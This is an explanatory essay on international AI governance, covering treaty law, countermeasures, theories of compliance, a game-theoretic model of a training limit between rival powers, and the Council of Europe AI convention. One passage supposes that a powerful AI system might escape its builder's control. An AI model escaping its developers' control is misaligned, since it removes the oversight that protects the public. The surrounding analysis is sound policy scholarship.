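# International law, multilateral agreements and AI governance when major powers bypass them

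## What binds a state that agrees to a rule on AI?

International AI governance is the collection of agreements, promises, standards and laws through which governments try to control artificial intelligence beyond their own borders. It has grown quickly and without much order. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles but no comprehensive global framework, according to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies and campaign groups take part in much of this work, but Natorski argues that states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide what to carry out.

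There is no world legislature above states. They take on most of their international obligations by consent, and they can usually decline. This gives particular weight to major powers, the states whose market, military or technology is large enough that others cannot easily replace their participation. For AI, these are chiefly the United States and China. When one of them avoids a shared rule, everyone else's options depend on the kind of rule and how far that state had committed itself.

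### Four kinds of instrument

A treaty is a written agreement governed by international law. The main rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty. Under its Article 2, a document can be a treaty whether it is called a "convention", a "protocol" or a "charter". The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty on AI that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Governments that join the convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

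A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal obligation. For example, governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain issued a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is now trying to define such documents. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), by the chair of the commission's drafting committee, gives the latest wording, which describes a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" and has no other binding effect under international law. The wording is provisional. The committee chose "as such" deliberately, because such an agreement can still serve as evidence of how states read a treaty and may be binding under a participant's domestic law.

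A treaty is still law even if it has no court to enforce it. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, noted that an agreement can be binding even if no party could bring a claim under it. An agreement is non-binding if it is political or if it falls under domestic law instead.

A technical standard is a shared specification for how to build, test or manage something. In 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Firms adopt it by choice, and it gains legal force only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

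The remaining kind is domestic law that reaches foreign companies, and the EU AI Act is the leading case. According to *EU's AI Act goes live* in Business Today, developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many tasks) must document technical details for regulators, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content to operate in the EU's single market. Regulators calculate fines on a firm's worldwide turnover. The Act binds the company but not its government. Washington never consented to it, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention even a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent.

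When the EU ratified the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

### What a signature does and what ratification adds

With most large treaties, a state signs first and decides later whether to ratify. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, so a government can end it with an announcement. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, applies this rule to the AI convention and places signature somewhere between full legal obligation and an empty gesture. Signature is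 probably closer to an empty gesture, because a state that signs and then simply passes no AI law has a good argument that it has not defeated the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. Article 26 then sets out the central rule, *pacta sunt servanda*, under which every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A treaty usually enters into force only after a minimum number of ratifications, and a state that ratifies earlier is not bound until then. The AI convention needs five. Portfolio reported that by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it and the United States had signed but not ratified, so the convention was not yet binding on anyone two years after it opened for signature.

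Once a treaty is in force for a state, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars that state from using its own law to justify a failure to perform. A government therefore cannot excuse a breach by saying that its parliament refused to pass the necessary statute.

The United States has likewise signed the Vienna Convention itself without ratifying it. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) records that the United States signed on 24 April 1970 and that President Nixon asked the Senate for its consent the following year. The Senate has never given it. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges from the American Society of International Law, quotes the State Department's settled position that "many of the provisions" are customary international law. Custom consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept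 them as law, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the matter. The United States thus accepts much of what follows here, but the State Department's position does not list which provisions it covers.

### How a state gets out

A state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 54). Many treaties contain an exit clause with a notice period, and a government that follows the clause leaves lawfully, however much damage its departure does.

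If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that withdraws remains responsible for what it did while it was a party (Article 70) and keeps any duty it would have under customary law anyway (Article 43). The treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number that first brought it into force (Article 55).

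### When a breach or a changed world releases the others

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows states to suspend or terminate a treaty over a breach only if the breach is "material", meaning a repudiation the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the other party may then do so. If it has more, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially harmed by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

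A broader release applies to treaties in which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the standard example. An agreement by rival states not to train AI systems above a certain size would probably qualify, since each would be holding back only because the others were. A convention that protects people from abusive uses of AI probably would not, because one government's mistreatment of its own citizens does not make it dangerous for another government to keep treating its citizens well.

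Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. The test is especially hard to meet for AI agreements because governments negotiate them expecting the technology to move fast, so a party that later complained of rapid progress would have trouble claiming it was unforeseen.

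States have still used the argument when they wanted a quick exit. The International Law Commission (2001) gives two examples in its commentary on state responsibility. The Netherlands suspended an aid treaty with Surinam in 1982 after the military government there cracked down on its opponents. In 1991 the members of the European Community suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia as fighting resumed, although its terms allowed only denunciation on six months' notice.

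### Countermeasures and the missing court

Besides suspending the broken treaty, an injured state can take a countermeasure, which means not performing some other obligation it owes the offender. This would ordinarily be unlawful. The standard statement of the rules on countermeasures is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts cite them widely.

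Articles 49 to 54 surround the practice with limits:

- Only a prior wrongful act justifies a countermeasure, and the injured state may aim it only at the state responsible, to induce that state to stop and make amends. Punishment is not a permitted purpose.
- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It has to end once the offender complies.
- It must be proportionate to the injury.
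- It may not involve force or impair fundamental human rights, and it may not touch the inviolability of diplomats.
- The injured state must first call on the offender to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.

A countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach, so a state could in principle answer the violation of an AI treaty by suspending an aviation agreement. However, proportionality is easier to show when both concern the same field. In a 1978 arbitration, France had refused to let an American airline change to a different-sized aircraft in London on its route from the US west coast to Paris, and the United States moved to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found that this was not clearly disproportionate, given the principle at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice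 ruled against Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, which was a response to Hungary unlawfully abandoning a joint dam project on the river. The court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. A state that takes countermeasures must judge for itself whether the other state broke the law, and if it is wrong, its own response is unlawful.

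Much of what newspapers call retaliation needs no such justification. International Law Commission commentary distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as cutting back diplomatic contact, ending voluntary aid or imposing some kinds of embargo. A government may do these things even if the other side has done nothing wrong. Trade is a partial exception. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised one another market access, and they need the organisation's authorisation to suspend those promises in response to another member's breach.

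Injured states often judge their own cases because nobody else can. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, hears a dispute between states only where both have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in advance for disputes in general. Under Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, a party can take a dispute to the Court on its own initiative only when it concerns peremptory norms, the few rules (such as the ban on genocide) from which no treaty may depart. Disputes over breach, withdrawal or changed circumstances go to conciliation, which ends in a report that the parties may ignore. The Commission called countermeasures a form of self-help in a system where "the impartial settlement of disputes through due process of law is not yet guaranteed".

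Self-help favours strong states, and the Commission conceded that inequality between states makes abuse more likely. If a small country suspends an obligation towards the United States, the effect there may be slight. Friendly states may not be able to help, because Article 54 leaves open whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures in the common interest. State practice is sparse and inconsistent. During the Kosovo crisis of 1998, Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required, then stopped the flights at once and argued that President Milosevic had forfeited his right to notice through his human rights record. This gap is serious for AI, because a laboratory accident that a government had promised to prevent might endanger everyone while injuring no particular state until it was too late.

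### Six ways around a rule

To bypass a shared rule, a state can refuse to join it, sign without ratifying, withdraw, break it, press others not to apply it, or set up a rival forum. These actions differ considerably in law, although they look similar and critics often describe them all as lawbreaking.

| Way of bypassing | Legal position | Where the limit lies |
|---|---|---|
| Not joining | Lawful | Custom still binds |
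| Signing but not ratifying | Lawful | No acts that defeat the treaty's purpose, until the state renounces its intention to join |
| Withdrawing | Lawful on the treaty's terms or with all parties' consent | Leaving in any other way can amount to a material breach |
| Breaching | Unlawful | Only recognised justifications, such as a valid countermeasure, excuse it |
| Pressing others not to apply the rule | Usually lawful | The pressure must not itself break an obligation |
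| Setting up a rival forum | Lawful | Duties under the earlier treaty continue |

Of the ways a state can bypass a rule, only breach is unlawful in itself. Under Article 13 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state commits a breach only if the obligation bound it at the time. A government that ignores a summit declaration therefore breaks its word but does not violate international law. Other states may not take countermeasures against it, though they may respond with unfriendly but lawful acts (retorsion). The same is true of a government that ignores the AI convention before it enters into force.

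Pressure on other governments is the least settled of the six. Under Article 18 of the Commission's articles, a state that coerces another into committing a wrongful act shares responsibility for it. The article does not define coercion, and it applies only where the coerced state would otherwise be breaking an international obligation. If Washington pushed Brussels into softening the AI Act, Article 18 would not ordinarily apply, because the EU is free to amend its own law. The pressure itself could still be unlawful, for example if Washington imposed a tariff that broke a trade commitment.

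### What AI rules take for granted

Because the law allows so much avoidance, international rules on AI depend on assumptions about how governments will behave. The simplest is that states will comply with their treaties and pledges. Compliance means only that a state's conduct matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused it, so a government that promises to do what it already does complies without changing its behavior.

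Mutual recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts another's tests, certificates or rules as good enough for its own market. Jurisdictions have no general duty to do this. Without a specific arrangement, a developer may have to repeat its conformity assessment (the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale) in each place where it wants to sell.

Laws that reach foreign companies depend above all on the assumption that a company's home government will not retaliate against the country regulating it. International law protects the regulating state least against such retaliation, because the limits on countermeasures apply only to acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A visa ban on foreign officials or an end to voluntary cooperation is usually lawful.

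## Why do states keep agreements that no court can enforce?

Courts decide very few disputes between governments. During the Cold War the International Court of Justice decided an average of one contested case a year, as the political scientist Beth Simmons noted in a 1998 review of theories of compliance. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a United Nations count of 808 treaties made in the decade to 1975. If governments keep these agreements, fear of being taken to court is unlikely to be the main reason.

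Chayes and Chayes, two American legal scholars, doubted that anyone could measure how often states comply with their agreements. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how a researcher should score that record. The claim that states break their word whenever it benefits them is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore took as a working assumption that states tend to comply, and gave three reasons why this is plausible. First, governments have little time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so officials routinely follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade the rest. Second, states help to write the treaties they join, so the terms partly reflect their interests. Third, officials generally believe that they ought to obey the law.

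### Unclear rules and weak governments

Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to vague treaty language, governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and the time that large economic and social changes take, rather than to deliberate choice.

Vague language is often intentional, because negotiators who cannot agree may settle on words that each side can read its own way. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only along the edge of their territory and facing outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably permitted. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across its own territory. Soviet officials claimed for years that it tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach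 and agreed to remove it. Some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build it.

A government's lack of means to comply matters most when a treaty is meant to change what private firms do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut air pollution must write regulations, hire inspectors and control power stations and drivers. Four years after states signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Wealthy governments also fail to control firms. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability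 to control such exports were presumably strongest.

A limit on AI training would have the same difficulty, because companies train most of the leading models. Some breaches would happen because a government failed to supervise its companies, and other governments might do better to offer it help than to punish it. The United States and China would have less excuse than most states, however, because both have the money and expertise to supervise a small number of large developers.

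Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty does not need perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and the United States similarly stayed in the ABM treaty throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute. It could do so because one misplaced radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a missile defence system. Such tolerance depends on each breach being small and taking a long time to have serious effects.

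### Treaties that require little

High compliance may also mean that states promised only what they were going to do anyway. Even full compliance can fail to achieve an agreement's purpose. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, as Chayes and Chayes acknowledge, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply with treaties and that formal punishment is rare. They argued that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to make and avoid those they expect to break. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time. The orchestra may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music, so a school board that only counts mistakes would wrongly conclude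 that rehearsals are useless.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure many famous agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

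Every estimate of a treaty's depth is crude, as Downs and colleagues partly admit, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for punishment, which seems to contradict their theory. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline. That may be right, but the same reply could be used to call almost any successful treaty shallow after the fact.

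Their model of a tariff agreement shows why the depth of an agreement should matter. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Under the model's assumptions, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5 percent cut. The threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can support a cut of about 37 percent, the largest that any threat of this kind can support.

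To deter cheating, a punishment must take away at least as much as the cheater gained, but Downs and colleagues point out that it need not equal the harm to the victim. This is in tension with the rule that countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. If secret AI training greatly benefited one state while causing others little immediate harm, a lawful countermeasure could be too small to deter it.

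The history of trade rules gives the theory some support. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed world trade from 1948, authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they also made authorisation automatic unless every member objected.

Pollution from oil tankers gives clearer evidence, because the rule changed while the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, so that they would not fill dirty oil tanks with seawater and pump it out again. Compliance became almost perfect although the equipment was expensive. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and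 detention in port cost a ship's operator about $20,000 a day. Supporters of the cooperative view credit the visibility of the new rule, while Downs and colleagues credit the penalty as well. Both changed at once, so the case cannot separate their effects.

Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But governments can threaten a penalty much more easily than they can plan a change in prices or ideas.

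### What a broken promise costs

A government that feels no duty to obey may still keep a promise because breaking it would harm its own interests. The other side may stop keeping its own promises (reciprocity) or impose a separate penalty such as a tariff (retaliation). Other governments may also trust the offender's next promise less (reputation). Reciprocity and retaliation work best between two states. In a treaty with a hundred members, the state that punishes a cheater bears the burden while every member shares the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the punishment to others.

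Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, argued in 2005 that treaties were unlikely to solve genuine problems of collective action among many states. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, accepted their assumption that states pursue only their own interests but replied that they had wrongly dismissed reputation. A state known to keep its word can make more credible promises and so obtain larger concessions in negotiations.

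In Guzman's model, observers know roughly what a state would gain by breaking a rule. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply even when that gain is fairly large, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only when it is small. A state's reputation changes only when its behaviour surprises them. Iceland would therefore earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a state in a civil war would lose little of its reputation by failing to send out environmental inspectors.

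By the same reasoning, if everyone already expects a powerful state to abandon an agreement when it becomes inconvenient, the state loses little additional trust by doing so. Likewise, a government gains almost no trust by keeping an AI pledge that only describes its existing policy.

Reputation may also be confined to one field. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so it might have a good one on trade treaties and a bad one on environmental treaties. Goldsmith and Posner took this as a reason to doubt that reputation matters much. Guzman argued instead that if only trade decisions affect a country's trade reputation, each breach of a trade agreement does more damage to it, and a country that wants future trade deals has a stronger reason to comply. The country has less reason to comply in a field where it expects few valuable deals. Guzman considers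 a complete separation between fields implausible, but he leaves open how much reputation carries over.

Chayes and Chayes expected that a violation of the ABM treaty's central promise would provoke hostility across the whole US-Soviet relationship. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk breached the treaty, though not its central promise. The United States linked the breach to future arms control agreements but never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty. The damage mostly stayed within arms control, but damage from a violation of the central promise might have spread further.

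States have little record of keeping or breaking binding agreements on AI. If they have a separate reputation in each field, they begin with little to lose in this one. Much also depends on whether governments treat a particular AI rule as a matter of trade or of security. Guzman thinks other pressures overwhelm the effect of law more often in national security than in trade. A country might therefore keep an agreement on testing AI products for export while breaking one on military systems, and lose little credibility on export testing.

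Guzman's account has trouble with some treaties even outside security. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of his fuller theory, applied that theory to human rights agreements and concluded that a broader idea of reputation is needed to explain why states join them at all.

### Pressure from inside a country

Simmons argues that treaties work through national courts and domestic politics. In the United States and many other countries, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law. Judges, legislators and campaigners may then be able to use it against their own government, even if no foreign state complains.

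In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space and claimed that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it to test them. Congress insisted on the traditional, stricter reading, and the Defense Department then set up a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied these rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The United States probably would not have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Domestic pressure made the administration comply with the American interpretation of the treaty, which other parties may not share.

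This route is also less reliable than it looks. In 1972 an American appeals court held that Congress can denounce a treaty if it sees fit and that the other branches can do nothing about it. Simmons observed in her review that theories linking democracy to compliance often rest on liberal principles and beliefs about the rule of law. Chayes and Chayes found it unclear whether democracies are more law-abiding. For AI, the route is mostly closed in the United States for now because the country has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention.

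### Restraint as a repeated game

The prisoner's dilemma has shaped most research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, according to Xinyuan Dai, who studies how these institutions provide information. In this model, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the two sides meet repeatedly, cooperation can survive because cheating today brings punishment later.

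Suppose two powers agree to limit the training of advanced AI systems. In each period, mutual restraint gives each power a payoff of 3, an open race gives each 1, and a power that cheats without detection gets 5. These numbers are illustrative. Each government also has a discount factor, δ, which measures how much it values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff today. A government with a δ of 0.9 values next period's payoff at 90 percent of today's.

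If a government keeps the agreement forever, its total payoff is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which equals 3/(1 − δ). If it cheats and the other side finds out immediately, it gets 5 once. The other side then stops restraining itself, and both get 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

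A government therefore keeps the agreement if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. This assumes that the punishment for breaking it, a return to racing, never ends. If the race lasts only two periods before restraint resumes, the government must value the next period at least about 62% as much as the present one. A single period of racing never deters a government that discounts the future at all.

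Detection usually takes time. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the cheater collects 5 in each period before the race begins, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. Restraint then holds only if the government values a payoff k periods from now at least half as much as the same payoff today. If k is 4, the discount factor must be at least 0.84.

A partner might also leave for its own reasons, such as an election. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in each period that the partner quits and an open race begins, whatever the other side has done. A government with a factor of 0.9 must multiply it by the 90 percent chance that the agreement survives, which gives 0.81. That is still enough if cheating is detected immediately, but if cheating stays hidden for four periods, a government that would otherwise have complied does better by cheating. With that delay, the government would keep complying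 only if the chance of departure were no more than about 6.5 percent per period. If a period is a year, a 10 percent risk amounts to roughly a one in three chance of departure over a four-year presidential term.

| Situation | Discount factor needed | Does a government with a factor of 0.9 keep the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate detection | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cheating hidden for four periods | 0.84 | Yes |
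| Hidden for four periods, with a 10% chance each period that the partner quits | 0.84, after adjusting for the risk | No, its factor falls to 0.81 |
| Immediate detection, but the cheater keeps a lead worth 2 a period | 0.67 | Yes |
| Immediate detection, but the cheater keeps a lead worth more than 3 a period | None is high enough | No |

The last two cases change what happens after the cheater is caught. If the cheater keeps a lead worth L in each later period, where equal racers would get 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − L). As L approaches 3, the required δ approaches 1. If L is above 3, the cheater gains immediately and remains better off than under the agreement. A more patient government then finds cheating more attractive because it gives more weight to the permanent lead. Only a penalty from outside the race, such as severe economic sanctions, could bring the value of the lead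 back below 3.

### Would the first cheater on AI win for good?

A government that breaks rules on documentation, labelling or routine testing is unlikely to gain a permanent lead. These rules fit the ordinary repeated game, and many are shallow enough to need little punishment. A limit on training the most capable systems is the difficult case. A state that secretly built a much stronger system might use it to speed up its own research, so that its advantage grew after discovery. Or rivals might erode the lead by copying the methods, stealing the model or using more computing power. A lead that fades has the same effect as a longer period of hidden cheating. If the benefits last eight periods instead of four, the required discount factor rises from 0.84 to about 0.92.

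Nobody has observed which of these would happen. Even a mistaken expectation of a permanent lead could break an agreement, because a government will act on what it expects. It may also break the agreement first because it fears that the other side expects such a lead.

Proposals for monitoring such a limit depend heavily on this question. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a secure processor on AI chips so that states can verify how others use them. They focus on detecting violations and assume that various forms of retaliation can deter detectable ones. That assumption is reasonable if the advantage from cheating is temporary. But if the first cheater gains a lasting lead worth more to it than keeping the agreement, even perfect detection is not enough unless other states can stop the training before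 it produces results.

Their figures also show that some kinds of cheating would stay hidden longer than others. They suggest that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If a state tampered with 1,000 chips during manufacture, this check alone would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but the chance would be only 0.1 percent if it tampered with a single chip. Breaking a limit on training would require many compromised chips, while one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the controlled system. The proposal includes other safeguards, so these are not the overall odds of detection.

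Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic than the lasting-lead case would suggest. Their stability analysis concludes that comprehensive agreements could hold under reasonable assumptions. The limitations they list include simple payoffs and all-or-nothing actions and outcomes. They also consider agreements that build rules into the chips. If the chips blocked forbidden training, a cheater would have to defeat the hardware before gaining anything, which would give the others more time to respond.

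Cheating might also be worth less than 5. If a government believes that a powerful system could escape its control, secretly building one is dangerous for the builder too. If the expected value of cheating falls below 3, each side does best to hold back as long as the other does, and no punishment is necessary. The main problem would then be how the two sides can reassure each other, and the cooperative methods of Chayes and Chayes are well suited to that. However, two governments may disagree about the danger, and the one that worries less will still be tempted to cheat.

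### What the game leaves out

The model treats each country as a single player, but companies decide much of what happens in AI development. A laboratory might break a limit without its government's knowledge, or a government might overlook a violation by a company it regards as a national asset. The two situations look alike from abroad, so the other side might punish a state that had tried to comply.

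Domestic politics changes what leaders gain from keeping an agreement over time. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders set penalties for breaking trade rules high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow some when industries at home apply unusual pressure. Leaders of countries with strong AI companies might want the same freedom in AI agreements. A leader who faces an election within a year may also give the future much less weight than the country's officials do, and a successor may not value the agreement at all.

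The two powers in the example are equal, but most states have no advanced AI industry and cannot threaten to race. They depend on the major powers' restraint but can do little to enforce it. Even between major powers, the stronger one may expect to win a race. If it values the race at 2 in each period instead of 1, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep the agreement when violations are detected immediately. If it values the race at more than 3, it would not want the agreement at all, and the weaker power could not deter it by threatening to race.

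## How have major powers shaped AI treaties before they take effect?

A major power can avoid a rule while governments are still drafting it. Other governments may offer it weaker terms if they consider its participation essential, and if the forum works by consensus, it can also block any agreement. The United States obtained looser terms in the Council of Europe's AI convention. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, opposition from Russia and the United States has so far kept other governments from starting to negotiate binding rules.

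### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, number 225 in its series, is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves most of the detail to national law. Each party must respect human rights in the use of AI and stop AI from undermining elections, courts and other democratic institutions. It must also follow seven principles: dignity and personal autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The wording is loose. For example, transparency requirements must be "adequate" and suited to the context, which leaves each government a lot of room to decide what is adequate.

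The duty to manage risk, in Article 16, is more practical. It requires governments to have procedures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems create for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This work continues throughout a system's life and includes weighing how severe and likely each harm is, keeping records and, where appropriate, testing the system before its first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

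Once the convention is in force, member governments will meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss how they apply it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. *The first international treaty on AI governance*, an article from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, criticised these arrangements because the conference has no fixed schedule and the reports have no common template. The lack of a template may be temporary, since the conference can set a format once it exists. But the conference has no power to penalise a government that reports badly.

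All these duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those companies create. Each party must declare which option it has chosen. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use.

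A government that rejects the convention's full obligations for companies must still do something about private AI, so the rule is not quite the opt-out that some commentators call it. The government's commitment can be very vague, however. The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations on this rule. The EU relies on its AI Act, and Norway promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any, and its declaration mostly repeats the words of the treaty.

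### Why companies received separate treatment

Many people involved in the early work wanted a broader treaty. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had asked for a binding instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and address all stakeholders. In 2021 the Council consulted more than 200 participants. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews about the negotiations, reports that most favoured a binding treaty, but they disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly.

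Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote in the drafting committee, while the United States, Canada and Japan attended as observers. Hoxtell nevertheless found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks and set much of the agenda. The United States had influence because it could refuse to join, and a treaty without the country that is home to most of the leading AI developers would have looked much less important.

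Biden administration officials wanted a treaty because they thought it could create agreement among democracies on how governments should and should not use AI. Some also saw it as useful in competing with China. But Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI at all, and the administration could act only under existing law, mainly through executive orders. Promising to regulate companies would have committed the United States to rules Congress had not agreed to. The administration therefore pushed for a treaty covering only government use, which it considered the most realistic basis for consensus.

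This argument is stronger than critics of the American position usually admit. If a president had accepted treaty duties that Congress then refused to implement, the United States would have breached the treaty. Promising only what the government could deliver was arguably more honest than promising more. But the argument doesn't explain why every other party needed the same freedom. Negotiators could have written a special rule for federal states or for countries without AI legislation, but they let all parties choose.

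*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, reports that America's non-European allies also supported the option, and that the United States might have left the talks without it. The article links the American position to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which it describes as covering only federal agencies. In fact, the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But it did not place general duties on private companies that use AI, so the article's broad comparison holds.

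The EU had less reason to resist than its strict rules might suggest. The Commission slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. By then the Commission mainly wanted to keep the convention from conflicting with the AI Act. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) point out in *Regulating AI from Europe* that the two texts reached their final form at almost the same time, in summer 2024. Officials in Brussels knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention, whatever the convention said about companies.

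Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU members also argued for a treaty that many countries would join rather than an ambitious one that few would, and the Commission agreed. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American request for flexibility on companies. Only campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now consistently pressed for stricter terms, including independent oversight and bans on some uses. They warned that the treaty might become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

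The exclusion of national security was less of a concession to Washington because the EU's own AI Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses.

An article from Australia's Lowy Institute conceded that the resulting standards are low and still took more than two years to negotiate, but defended them as a basic floor. That defence is strongest for governments with few rules of their own and weaker for private AI, where a state can meet the standard with measures that it need not specify in its declaration. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the convention's effectiveness, but thinks the flexible text makes it easier for countries around the world to join and to adapt to new technology.

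### One ratification in two years

The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, along with the United Kingdom, Israel, the EU and six smaller European states. That month, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty lacked enforcement and contained loopholes. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026.

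An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claims that the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. But the database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and it does not list France.

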